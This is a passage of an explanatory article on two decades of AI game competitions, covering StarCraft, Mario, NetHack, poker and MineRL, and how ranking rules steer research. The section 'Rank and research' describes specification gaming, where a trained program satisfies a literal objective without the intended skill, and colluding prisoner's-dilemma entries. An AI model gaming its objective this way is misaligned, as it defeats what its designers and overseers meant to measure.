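# What two decades of AI game competitions show about how contests steer research

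## What is an AI game competition, and how does one work?

An AI game competition is a tournament in which computer programs play a game without human help and the organisers rank them by their results. Computer chess has had championships since the 1970s. From about 2004, researchers started contests in many other games, including poker, Super Mario, StarCraft and Minecraft, usually attached to an academic conference. *How to Run a Successful Game-Based AI Competition* (2016), a short guide for organisers, names benchmarking algorithms and attracting new researchers as two common uses of these contests.

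A competition must produce a winner, unlike a benchmark, which *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) defines as a set of test cases that shows how an algorithm behaves on different kinds of problem. Competition organisers must therefore specify what winning means. Volz and Naujoks argue that this choice implicitly favours some types of approach over others.

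### One entry, from the call to the published code

StarCraft: Brood War is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army, in real time and without seeing most of what the opponent does. Its longest-running annual contest belongs to the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). This section follows the 2011 edition because its detailed rules are still online.

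The process starts with a call for participation. For 2011 the organisers offered 30 places, named the ten maps in advance and specified the computers. A submitted program, called an entry or bot, plays through a programming interface instead of a screen and mouse. The interface is a software library that reports the state of the game and accepts commands. The game calls the bot once per frame, about 24 times a second, and under the StarCraft AI Competition's *Revised Rules* the bot had 42 milliseconds to answer. It lost the match if it overran badly, for instance by taking more than a second on ten frames. Interfaces for other games can be much smaller. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, 2013) describes one that gives the program a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario, plus a few numbers, and takes back one of 16 actions every 40 milliseconds.

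Few people start from nothing, because organisers usually supply a baseline, a working example entry that newcomers can modify. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition now offers a complete bot, UAlbertaBot, and asks entrants to change it significantly before submitting it. Halite, an online strategy contest of 2016–17, had a simpler baseline that moved its pieces at random. Spector and Truell (2017) point out in *The Design and Implementation of Modern Online Programming Competitions* that a beginner could submit this baseline and appear in the rankings without writing any code.

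Each entrant to the 2011 StarCraft contest emailed the organisers two archives, one containing the program ready to run and the other its source code. The organisers compiled the source themselves and excluded any bot they could not build. Because they also had a bot in the tournament, they took two precautions. Before accepting anyone's files, they sent round a checksum of their own files (a short code that changes if the files change), so that they could not quietly improve their bot after reading a rival's code. Each entrant also supplied a random number, which the organisers combined with a number they had already published to choose the maps, so that nobody could pick favourable ones.

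In *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, Čertický, Churchill and colleagues (2018) recall that one person started every game of the 2010 competition by hand on two laptops. That allowed only about 60 games in an elimination format, and some people complained that the results depended too much on the luck of the pairings. For 2011 the organisers switched to a round robin, in which every entry plays every other entry, and to software that ran the games unattended. A central server sends two bots and a map to a pair of free computers, starts the game, and collects the result and a replay. The 13 entries made 78 pairings, and each pair played 30 times, for a total of 2,340 games. The bot with the highest percentage of wins took first place.

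Afterwards the organisers publish nearly everything. A results page of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition has source code, replays, maps and crash logs, along with a table of wins, losses, crashes and time-outs. The runner-up had 274 losses and 97 time-outs, so slow code may account for a fair share of its defeats. Čertický and colleagues explain that the organisers made publication compulsory in 2011 to make cheating easier to spot and to let newcomers build on older bots. *Steamhammer*, for example, descends from UAlbertaBot and has a version for the 2026 contest.

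### How entries choose their moves

The most direct way to build a bot is with hand-written rules, in which a programmer specifies what the bot does, such as "train another worker whenever there is money for one". These rules tend to be full of domain knowledge, meaning facts about one game that do not carry over to other tasks, like the price of a StarCraft worker.

Search means choosing a move by simulating possible futures and comparing the results. A Mario program at the edge of a gap can simulate both running on and jumping, find that running ends in the pit, and jump. This requires a forward model, a simulator of the game that the program can query to see what an action would do. Some contests supply one. In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), entries play simple arcade-style games that their developers have not seen, and entries in the planning divisions can copy the current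 state of the game and simulate what happens next. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a minimal sample program that tries each available action once in the simulator, then picks the one that best combines a high score with a short distance to other characters and doorways.

Other methods replace some of the programmer's instructions with training. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In MineRL, a Minecraft contest, programs had to obtain a diamond, which requires a long chain of tools and materials. The first step in the chain earned a reward of 1 and each later step earned double the one before, with a bigger jump for the diamond (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). A program that starts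 by acting almost at random will occasionally complete the first step, collect the reward, and become more likely to repeat what it did.

Imitation learning trains a program to copy recorded human play. One MineRL team trained a neural network on a large set of recordings of people playing Minecraft. A broader family of methods, learning from human feedback, uses people's demonstrations, comparisons or corrections in place of a programmed reward. Someone might watch two clips of a bot building a house and pick the better one, and training then pushes the bot towards building the way people prefer. Many entries mix several of these methods, so a "learning bot" may still contain a lot of hand-written code.

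### How organisers decide who won

In head-to-head contests, such as those for StarCraft and poker, entries play one another and the results determine the ranking. In score contests, each entry plays alone and the organisers compare scores. The first Mario contest, for example, ranked entries by how far they got through 40 levels. Other contests depend on human judges. For one Mario ranking, about a hundred spectators watched videos of people and programs playing and said which players they thought were human.

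That ranking belonged to a separate track, which is a division of a competition with its own rules and winner. The Mario competition eventually had four tracks. One rewarded getting through levels, and another let a program attempt a single level 10,000 times and then scored its next attempt. The third was for humanlike play, and the fourth was for programs that generated levels for people to enjoy.

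Even when the game stays the same, the scoring rule can affect the ranking. The IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition*, for a small strategy game, gives 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. Poker is harder to score because a player can win by a little or a lot. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, report two tournaments, one ranked by total money won and the other by the number of opponents beaten. In the money tournament, one bot beat all three rivals, and the other three bots beat one opponent each. Counting opponents beaten would have tied those three, but ranking by money separated them. The third-placed bot owed its position to the large sum it won from the last-placed bot. The AAAI notice for the following year's event described the two relevant qualities as robustness, the ability to beat any opponent, and the ability to learn to win more money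 from weak ones.

Poker researchers also measure exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to an opponent built to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random player but loses every round to one who always plays paper. A tournament reveals that weakness only if someone enters the paper player.

Organisers also have to decide what entrants may see beforehand. If entrants can practise on the levels used for ranking, they can tune their programs to them. A held-out test prevents this by using levels, maps or games that entrants could not see. GVGAI has public games for practice, a hidden set on which entrants can check their provisional rank, and another hidden set that decides the winner. MineRL's organisers went further in their final round. Teams submitted a training procedure, which the organisers ran from scratch for six days in a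 version of Minecraft with unfamiliar textures.

Halite was more open and used a leaderboard, a public ranking updated as entries are scored. For three months, players could watch replays, improve their bots and resubmit them, and whoever led at the end won.

### Who runs, pays for and enters them

University researchers organise most of these contests, though two school students, Benjamin Spector and Michael Truell, designed Halite, which the investment firm Two Sigma sponsored. Spector and Truell mention publicity and recruitment as reasons for companies to help. The sums are often modest. For MineRL in 2019, Microsoft gave $500 of computing credit to each of 50 people who lacked the hardware to take part, then $1,500 of credit and a $1,200 travel grant to each team in the final round. Computer time can matter as much as prize money, and the University of Alberta supplied 34 months of it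 for the 2007 poker contest.

Entrants range from individuals and students to universities and companies. The five poker teams of 2006 included three universities and two individuals, one in California and one in Denmark. The University of Alberta both hosted and entered that contest, as it later did in StarCraft. Facebook's AI researchers have entered a StarCraft tournament that began as a course exercise for 50 students in Bratislava. Some contests receive no entries. The QMUL Game AI Group (2022), at Queen Mary University of London, counted three of these among the 18 contests at that year's IEEE Conference on Games.

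### A short timeline

The first contest in the table revived the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had made famous in the 1980s. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Lewis (2004), in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, reported on this 20th-anniversary rerun, which added noise so that programs sometimes misread each other's moves.

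| Year | Contest | What entries do |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma rerun | Cooperate with or betray other programs over many rounds |
| 2005 | General game playing | Read the formal rules of an unfamiliar game, then play it |
| 2006 | Computer poker | Play two-player Texas Hold'em |
| 2009 | Mario | Run through levels of a Super Mario clone |
| 2010 | StarCraft | Fight other bots in a real-time war game |
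| 2014 | General video games (GVGAI) | Play unseen arcade-style games |
| 2019 | MineRL | Learn to obtain a diamond in Minecraft |
| 2021 | NetHack Challenge | Survive in a dungeon game whose levels change every time |
| 2021 | BASALT | Carry out Minecraft tasks that people judge |
| 2025 | Kaggle Game Arena | Language models play chess and other games against each other |
| 2026 | IEEE Conference on Games | Nine separate competitions |

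The IEEE CoG's *Competitions* page lists a 2026 programme that mixes old formats with new ones. Human judges assess computer-generated Minecraft settlements and try to tell bots from people in a shooting game. Teams of language models play the word game Codenames. In a fighting-game contest, entrants may only write prompts for a language model or fine-tune a small one.

### Rank and research

Entrants win by ranking high, but organisers usually want something besides a winner. MineRL's organisers wanted algorithms that use human recordings to learn from far fewer attempts. The stated purpose of the AIIDE contest is to foster and evaluate AI research on real-time strategy games. Match results can't measure research progress directly, so organisers have to use rank as a proxy, and entrants can rank higher without advancing research, even when nobody cheats. Perez-Liebana and colleagues cite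 a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years. The entries got better at finishing races fast, but they also included more and more engineering specific to that game, and arguably less general AI.

An exploit raises an entry's rank through a hole in the rules, scoring or software, without the skill that the organisers meant to measure. A trained program can do something similar without being told to, which researchers call specification gaming. It satisfies the literal objective but misses what the designer wanted, like a racing bot that circles forever collecting bonus points and never finishes the lap. It is not always clear whether an entry is an exploit or a legitimate solution. The winners of the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest, from the University of Southampton, entered programs that recognised one another by a fixed sequence of opening moves and then colluded. Lewis presents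 this as a technical solution to cooperating over a noisy channel, which it was, but anyone who wanted to know which single strategy does best among strangers would have reason to call it an exploit.

MineRL's organisers gave separate research prizes for two opposite approaches, hoping that later teams would explore more widely even if their scores suffered. They evidently did not trust ranking alone to encourage this. A contest rewards rank, but work that raises a team's rank may not advance the research goal. Judging when it does requires looking beyond the list of winners to what their programs did and whether their methods were useful outside the contest.

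## Why did search and hand-written rules beat learning in Mario and NetHack?

The Mario competition of 2009 and the NetHack Challenge of 2021 were open to programs of any kind, and learning programs lost badly in both. They lost to search in Mario and to hand-written rules in NetHack, where the rules in the top entries often ran to thousands of lines. The two sets of winners had quite different advantages, so the results don't simply show that learning wasn't good enough yet. Later experiments make it possible to check some of those advantages.

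### How A* cleared every Mario level

The contest used an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. that generates its own levels. The organisers, Togelius and colleagues, had removed all randomness from the game and modified it so it could run several thousand times faster than normal. Fifteen programs entered in August 2009, and each had 40 milliseconds to choose each action.

Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won with a program that cleared all 40 levels. All it did was search, using A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the quickest route to a goal. A* gives each situation it considers a number, *f* = *g* + *h*. Here *g* is the time already spent getting there and *h* is an estimate of the time still needed. In Mario, the goal might be the right-hand edge of the visible area, and *h* the time Mario would take to reach it at full speed with nothing in the way.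 The method then goes like this:

1. Put the current situation on a list.
2. Take the situation with the lowest *f* off the list.
3. Use the forward model to simulate each action available there. Discard any result in which Mario dies, work out *f* for the rest, and add them to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the situation that comes off the list is at the goal, or until time runs out. Then play the first action on the best path found.

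Suppose the edge is 20 time steps away and there is a pit in between. After five steps of running, *g* is 5 and *h* is 15, for a total of 20. Jumping is slightly slower, so the total after five steps on that path is 21. A* follows the running path first because its total is lower. Two steps later, every continuation ends in the pit, so the search returns to the jumping path. As long as *h* never overestimates the time remaining, the first complete path to come off the list is the fastest. The estimate also greatly reduces the computation, because the program rarely simulates standing still or running left.

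Mario suited search almost perfectly. According to Business Insider's *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*, Baumgarten used the game's own open-source code to simulate moves. Because the game had no randomness, a copy of it could predict the result of each move very accurately. The levels also ran from left to right, so moving towards the right-hand edge nearly always brought Mario closer to finishing.

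Several entrants used neural networks or evolutionary methods. Evolutionary methods score many candidate programs, keep the better ones and vary them. Such a controller typically turns a description of the screen directly into a button press, so it relies on training to predict how far a jump carries or where an enemy will be in half a second. The A* program could calculate both by simulating the game. Togelius and colleagues report that no learning entry came close to the search programs. Boyer (2009), in *A Better Mario Built*, described Baumgarten as only just ahead of second place, so the runner-up was presumably another search program.

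Togelius told Business Insider that the organisers were "a bit dismayed" to see the problem solved so easily. Before the contest, Baumgarten had posted a video of his program that drew about a million views and put some people off competing. But the game's code was open to everyone, and a learning entry could have used a simulator too. The 2009 result is better evidence that an accurate simulator is valuable than that learning works badly in general.

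### Dead ends

The organisers wanted the 2010 levels to separate the best entries again, so they changed the generator to produce dead ends. At some forks only one branch led on, and a program could not identify it from the information available there.

This hurt A* in two ways. A forward model cannot simulate parts of the level that have not yet come into view. The estimate *h* also becomes misleading, because a spot deep inside a dead end is near the right-hand edge and so looks close to the goal. The search has to work through all the more promising-looking situations inside the dead end before it turns back. With 16 actions per step, there are over a million possible sequences of five steps, which cover only a fifth of a second of play. Many of those sequences end in nearly the same place, but 40 milliseconds is still too short to search far ahead.

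All the pure search programs did worse than the year before, and none of the nine entries cleared every level. The winner was REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon of the University of Southern Maine. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce rules for high-level behaviour and froze the rules before submission. A* then worked out the button presses needed to carry them out. This division presumably left A* with smaller problems to solve.

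REALM was partly a success for learning, but perhaps a small one. According to a teaching wiki at TU Berlin, further attempts to improve the evolutionary process brought no noticeable gain, and much of the final version's strength came from tuning the hard-coded actions. In the developers' tests, the plain A* program played clearly better than REALM on levels without dead ends. REALM made more mistakes and timed its jumps less exactly, but it could choose actions fast enough on the new levels.

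### Mario contests with other goals

Programs that learned while playing had done poorly in 2009, so the organisers gave them their own track, with 10,000 practice runs on the level that counted. Four teams entered in 2010. A version of REALM won again, this time with its evolutionary algorithm still running after submission. Practice on this scale mostly helps a program finish one known level faster and with a higher score, which is a narrower skill than coping with a new one. (Neither this track nor the main one attracted enough entries for an official result after 2010.)

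Search had less of an advantage when the organisers rewarded humanlike play instead of progress. Baumgarten's program always ran, and it jumped from the last pixel of a platform, which no human player does consistently. In the 2012 track for humanlike play, the best of three entries convinced 26% of spectators that it was human, and no program did as well as the most convincing person. The best entry came from a team at Blekinge Institute of Technology and used artificial potential fields, in which goals attract the character and dangers repel it. Spectators' comments suggested that hesitation, such as standing still or breaking off a move, looked especially human.

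In the level-generation track, each person played a tutorial level, and two competing generators received a record of how the person had done. Each generator then built a level for that player, who chose a favourite. Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, won in 2010 against five other teams with a simple generator that passed along the level several times, adding one type of item on each pass. Players generally liked levels from complex generators less, and the generators that used optimisation to adapt levels to a player's style came last. Adaptation succeeded in 2012, when the winners, from National Taiwan Normal University, scored each player on things like coins and enemies and used the scores to choose between types of terrain.

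### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s that draws its world in text characters. The player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get back out. Death is permanent, and each new game has a new dungeon. Facebook AI promised "a showdown between neural and symbolic methods" in *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021). In practice, "symbolic" meant hand-written. The organisers eventually offered $20,000 across four tracks: best overall, best neural, best symbolic, and best from an academic or independent team.

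Entries played a rotating set of starting characters, some much weaker than others. The organisers ranked entries by number of games won, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. Nobody won a game, so the median decided the ranking, and some entrants adapted their play to it, for instance by keeping the character on the first few levels. In the final phase, the best 15 entries in each track could submit three versions, each of which played 4,096 games.

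*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. Symbolic entries took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The best single game by a symbolic entry scored five times as high as the best by a neural one. Even so, 5,300 is a little above what the NetHack community calls a beginner's score, and winning human games average nearly 7 million.

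AutoAscend had two main parts. One tracked the state of the game, including previously visited levels, the contents of bags and which monsters were peaceful. The other was a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of strategies in which urgent ones could interrupt the rest. For example, the bot stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and interrupted a fight if it needed emergency healing.

In a fight, the program used a formula to score 34 possible actions and took the highest-scoring one. It could move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that scares off some monsters. It had three rules for food: eat safe, fresh corpses until full; otherwise eat carried rations when hungry; and pray when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. Its programmers took damage calculations from NetHack's source code and wiki, and added a rule against punching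 floating eyes, which paralyse anyone who does so. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), a later paper on language-model players, summarises the overall plan as staying on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descending quickly. It also notes that results depended heavily on the starting character, with the Valkyrie, a strong fighter, doing best.

The best neural entry, RAPH, used a trained network only for fighting. Hand-written code explored, ate, managed the inventory, decided when the network should take over, and prepared the network's input. Kakao Brain's entry, which Hambro and colleagues present as the best fully neural approach, was trained only by reinforcement learning. Each of its networks trained for 10 billion steps, and five of the weaker characters had separate networks, each with its own reward. RAPH finished ahead of it, so the gap between hand-written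 rules and learning from scratch was wider than the headline figure.

Neural bots had also improved quickly, which the headline result doesn't show. The neural side's median was nearly five times that of the baseline that researchers had published with the NetHack software in 2020. By these ratios, the best neural entry scored roughly 1,900 and the old baseline roughly 400. If the fivefold figure refers to RAPH, as seems likely, some of the gain came from hand-written code. But the neural entrants could draw on about a year of published work in this environment, whereas people had been writing NetHack bots by hand for much longer. The contest measured where each approach stood in 2021, and there is no comparable figure for how quickly the hand-written bots were improving.

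### Which explanations hold up?

Hambro and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Programmers could write down a strategy such as "Find Minetown" directly, while a learning program had to discover it by choosing among 113 possible actions with little reward along the way. It was unclear how to give a learning program the contents of the NetHack wiki. Learning programs also struggled to connect an action with consequences much later in the game. These interpretations are reasonable, but the contest did not test them by changing one factor at a time.

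Access to a forward model explains much of the result in Mario but very little of the one in NetHack. Facebook AI pointed out that NetHack entries could not reset the game, which ruled out the usual forms of search by simulation. AutoAscend simulated a few small things, such as how a wand's ray might bounce off walls, but its programmers had to write those simulations themselves.

Time limits don't explain either result well. In Mario, the 40-millisecond limit constrains a program that simulates thousands of futures far more than a small neural network that only has to react. If the limit favoured anyone in 2009, it favoured the learning programs, which lost. It began to hurt search only when the levels became harder. In NetHack, the development phase allowed both sides two hours for 512 games, or one every 14 seconds.

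Sparse reward cannot explain why learning lost in Mario, where a program could measure its progress at every step. There is better evidence that it mattered in NetHack. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained programs for 40 billion steps with a two-level method. The upper level repeatedly chose how to weight five rewards, including ones for exploring the map, eating and finding better armour, and the lower level acted to collect them. An earlier method, from *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), could pursue only one of its rewards at a time. The two-level method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the researchers made the upper level fairly short-sighted. Adding more types of reward generally helped. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit came more from better exploration than from long-term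 reasoning.

That supports the organisers' point that useful strategies are hard to find by chance. It supports their point about distant consequences less strongly, although in the same study, giving more weight to future rewards improved ordinary reinforcement learning up to a point. A person who knew the game chose the five rewards, so this approach also relied on programmers' knowledge, though in a different way.

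Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested that knowledge most directly in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. They had 14 language models play NetHack without further training, using either individual game commands or 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. The software tracked the map and inventory in both cases. The average score was 84 with commands and 318 with skills. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with skills and 3% without.

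They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning. With individual commands, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 22 points to 203. With skills, the same model scored 178 before any training and 550 after the same number of updates. Hand-written knowledge therefore raised the score nearly as much as the whole training run, and combining the two worked better than either alone. But skills also pack many keystrokes into one decision, which cut the number of model calls in the first experiment about fivefold and brought rewards closer to the decisions that earned them. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of programmers' knowledge from that of sparse reward. Perhaps no study can, since much of what an expert knows about NetHack is which long sequences of actions are worth trying.

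### Does the ordering still hold?

Three years after the challenge, *Syllabus* (2024), a paper on training curricula, described reinforcement learning on NetHack as still behind both hand-written programs and programs that imitate recorded play. Language models also made little progress in the game. In the first results from *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, the best model averaged 1.57% on progression, which uses the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached to estimate how often human players who got that far went on to win. The best single run reached dungeon level 3.

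Language models have improved a great deal since then. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) a log of everything that had happened and let them search it with code. The agents' best first game reached 25.7%, while the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%. When an agent played the same dungeon five times and kept its log, the best attempt reached 40.8%. Neither the 25.7% nor the 40.8% is comparable with AutoAscend's median over thousands of unfamiliar dungeons, because both are the best results from small sets of runs, and an agent that replays a dungeon can remember the map.

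In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) used the environment from the 2021 challenge and reported in-game scores, which makes their results easier to compare. They let language models write tools and notes to use in later games, but did not change the models. The mean score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 2,019 in its first 30 games to 5,831 in its last 50. Five other models showed no reliable improvement.

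AutoAscend would probably still be ahead of Opus 5.5 on equal terms, though no direct comparison settles it. Opus 5.5's mean score of 5,831 is slightly higher than AutoAscend's 5,300, but AutoAscend's figure is a median across all the characters. NetHack scores have a long upper tail, so a mean is usually well above the median. Opus 5.5 also always played a Valkyrie and had an expert guide to consult, and one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000. Reinforcement learning is harder to compare. Matthews and colleagues believe that their method reaches parts of the game more consistently than any earlier work, but they trained it to explore the map instead of to score points.

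A proper answer would require rerunning the 2021 test with current programs. Opus 5.5 had used about $1,070 of computing, including revisions to its notes, when its scores levelled off after 110 games. At that rate, the test's 4,096 games would cost about $40,000.

The distinction between learning and hand-written programs has started to blur, because trained models now write such programs themselves. By its eleventh round of NetHack games, Opus 5.5 was relying on 2,713 lines of Python it had written, including a controller that blocked prayer when it was dangerous. In the same study's chess games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first chose its own moves and lost. It later wrote a chess engine to choose them, and won one game by checkmate against the same level of opponent. Much like the human winners, the models used search in chess, which they could simulate, and rules and safeguards in NetHack,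 which they could not.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write complete game-playing programs. One test used a dungeon game that the researchers had never published, so the agents could not have read a guide to it. Programs by GPT-6 Astra won 97.9% of games on unseen dungeons. Agents that had to write a program in one go, without trying the game, averaged at most 27%, which suggests that most of the useful knowledge came from experiments during development. The finished programs don't call a language model while they play, so they would have competed in the NetHack Challenge's symbolic track.

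## What did the StarCraft tournaments reward?

A StarCraft bot has milliseconds to act, as in Mario, and no forward model of the whole game, as in NetHack. It also faces an opponent whose moves it mostly can't see. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, estimates that a player has between 10^50 and 10^200 possible combinations of commands in a single frame, compared with about 35 legal moves in a chess position. The estimate assumes that the player has between 50 and 200 units, the maximum, and that each can do about ten things. A 25-minute game lasts 36,000 frames.

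Programmers split the game into smaller problems. Strategy, such as what to build, plays out over minutes. Tactics, such as where a group of units should fight, play out over perhaps half a minute, and control of single units changes every second. A bot can use a different method at each level, so few winners relied on hand-written rules, search or learning alone.

Players also choose one of three sides, called races. Zerg units are cheap, weak and quick to produce, Protoss units are strong and expensive, and Terran units are versatile. Two other annual tournaments often attracted the same bots as the AIIDE contest. One was part of the conference on Computational Intelligence in Games (CIG), and the other was the Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT), which grew out of the course in Bratislava.

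### The first winners

Overmind, by a large team from the University of California, Berkeley, won the main AIIDE event in 2010. It played Zerg and relied on Mutalisks, which are fast flying units. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* describes how Overmind defended its base until it had enough Mutalisks, then patrolled the edge of the enemy base with them and picked off anything undefended. It steered them with potential fields, the technique that later did well in the humanlike Mario track. Overmind did not return in 2011. Its team said early attacks by any of the three races beat it easily, and they did not want to publish its code, which the new rules required them to do.

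Skynet, by the British software engineer Andrew Smith, won the next two AIIDE contests and the first three CIG contests that produced a winner. It used prepared Protoss strategies for each stage of the game, and Churchill credits its sound economy and early defence for its success against more aggressive bots. In 2011 it won 26 of its 30 games against UAlbertaBot but lost 19 of 30 to the third-placed bot, Aiur, even though UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against Aiur. Because results depended so much on the matchup, a bot could gain a lot by changing its strategy to suit the opponent.

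### How UAlbertaBot chose an opening

In 2012 the organisers began letting bots save files, so a bot could remember its earlier games against an opponent. In each round, every pair of bots played once. The tournament software then copied the saved files to a folder that the bots could read in the next round, so no bot gained an advantage from the order of games within a round.

UAlbertaBot had three hand-written openings that year, all early attacks. One used Zealots, the basic Protoss foot soldiers, another used Dragoons, which shoot from a distance, and the third used Dark Templar, which are invisible to most units. The bot had to learn during games that counted which opening worked best against each opponent. If it kept repeating its most successful opening so far, it could miss a better one, but trying another risked a loss.

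UAlbertaBot made the choice with a formula called UCB-1. In its standard form, the formula gives each opening the score

*w*/*n* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of wins with that opening against this opponent, *n* is the number of games with it, and *N* is the number of games against this opponent with all the openings together. The first term is the opening's win rate. The second is a bonus for openings that the bot has rarely tried, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The bot tries everything once, then always plays the opening with the highest score.

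Suppose it has played 30 games against one opponent:

| Opening | Wins | Games | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealots | 14 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Dragoons | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| Dark Templar | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.37 |

The bot plays Dragoons next, despite their poor record, because five games are weak evidence. If it loses, their score falls to 1.40, which is still the highest, so it plays them again. A second loss lowers the score to 1.28, just below that of Zealots, and the bot tries Dark Templar. It goes back to Zealots only after losing that game too. At a 70% win rate, Zealots would have won about two of those three games.

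In the actual tournament, UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% at the start to 68.6% at the end. The 68.6% covers all its games, so it must have won more often than that in the later rounds. It still came third. Its Dragoon and Dark Templar openings were badly implemented, and it eventually settled on Zealots every time. Churchill, who led the UAlbertaBot team and organised the contest, calculates that playing Zealots throughout would have earned second place. The bot finished 60 wins behind Aiur over 1,656 games, or fewer than seven wins per opponent, so even a modest number of games wasted on the weaker openings was enough to keep it out of second.

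A version that only played Zealots came second at CIG that year, ahead of Aiur. The two contests aren't strictly comparable, though, because CIG used different maps and its file saving didn't work properly, which may have hurt bots that relied on learning.

UCB-1 worked as intended, but it could only choose among openings that people had written. Aiur had better openings, including an early attack with defensive towers that other bots were not ready for in 2012. In the 2015 contest, Aiur's win rate rose from 63% to 73% between rounds 20 and 90.

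### When to retreat

The other big change to UAlbertaBot in 2012 was a battle simulator called SparCraft. The 2011 version waited until it had a certain number of Zealots, then sent them to the enemy base in a steady stream and never retreated. The 2012 version used the simulator to estimate who would win a fight, attacked if it predicted a win, and otherwise fell back towards its base.

This combat simulation is a small forward model of the kind that won the Mario contest, though UAlbertaBot's programmers had to write it themselves. Nobody could simulate a whole game of StarCraft against an unseen opponent, but a fight between visible units is much easier to simulate because it is short and each unit's strength is known. The simulations are still simplified. In a similar one in Facebook's later bot, for example, every enemy unit attacked whatever was closest.

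The simplifications sometimes led bots to make mistakes. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's report on its 2015 event describes a game against a human expert in which UAlbertaBot's simulator ignored an upgrade to the enemy's range, so the bot's soldiers walked into fire. In another game, the simulator in a bot called tscmoo predicted a defeat, and the bot's units scattered as they retreated.

UAlbertaBot won the AIIDE contest in 2013. It had a search program that planned build orders, the sequences in which a base produces buildings and units. Solid engineering mattered a great deal at this stage. A newcomer called Ximp crashed in every game on one of the ten maps that year, and Churchill thinks it would easily have come third without that bug. The same version of UAlbertaBot finished seventh in 2014, when IceBot won both AIIDE and CIG.

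### Rushes and long memories

Three new Zerg bots took the top places at AIIDE in 2015. The most straightforward was ZZZKBot, by Chris Coxe, which came second. It played a rush, giving up on building an economy to attack with cheap units as early as possible. Its average game lasted six and a half minutes, less than half the tournament average. To stop a rush, a bot usually has to switch its workers from gathering resources to fighting, and few programmers had written code for that. ZZZKBot had no battle simulator and did very little that was technically new.

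The winner, tscmoo, had many strategies and chose among them by their past results. It won 88.5% of its games to ZZZKBot's 87.8%, which the organisers called a statistical tie. They noted that ZZZKBot would have finished ahead if the contest had stopped after as many games as in 2014. Neither bot crashed, although the tournament had 1,351 crashes.

ZZZKBot came second in 2016 and won in 2017, although the organisers had doubted that it would do so well again once everyone knew about its rush. By 2017 it had four kinds of rush and kept a record of which ones had worked against each opponent.

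The 2016 winner, Iron, did not learn. It treated each unit as a separate program that could switch between 25 hand-written behaviours. In 2017 Iron led for most of the tournament, but its win rate slowly fell as other bots adapted to it. Čertický and colleagues report that ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which both learned which strategies to use, overtook it around round 85 of 110. If the organisers had run only 80 rounds, Iron would have won. The value of this kind of learning therefore depended on how many times the organisers had the same bots play each other.

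Čertický and colleagues also list the methods of 15 bots active in 2017. All 15 used hand-written rules, 11 used simulation, nine learned from saved files, and only five used what they class as machine learning. That last category is loose, since it includes ZZZKBot, whose learning consisted of rules for picking a rush, but leaves out cpac, whose neural network copied recorded games to decide which units to produce. MegaBot used a method much like UAlbertaBot's to choose between three complete bots, including Skynet.

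The other two tournaments were broadly similar. ZZZKBot won CIG in 2015 and 2017, and tscmoo won it in 2016. CIG originally kept its maps secret to encourage more general bots, but the organisers found that entrants rarely used knowledge of particular maps, and began announcing the maps in 2016. Search was more prominent at SSCAIT, where LetaBot won the student division three times in a row. LetaBot planned how groups of units moved with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It also extracted build orders from articles on a fan-written wiki.

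### Facebook and Samsung

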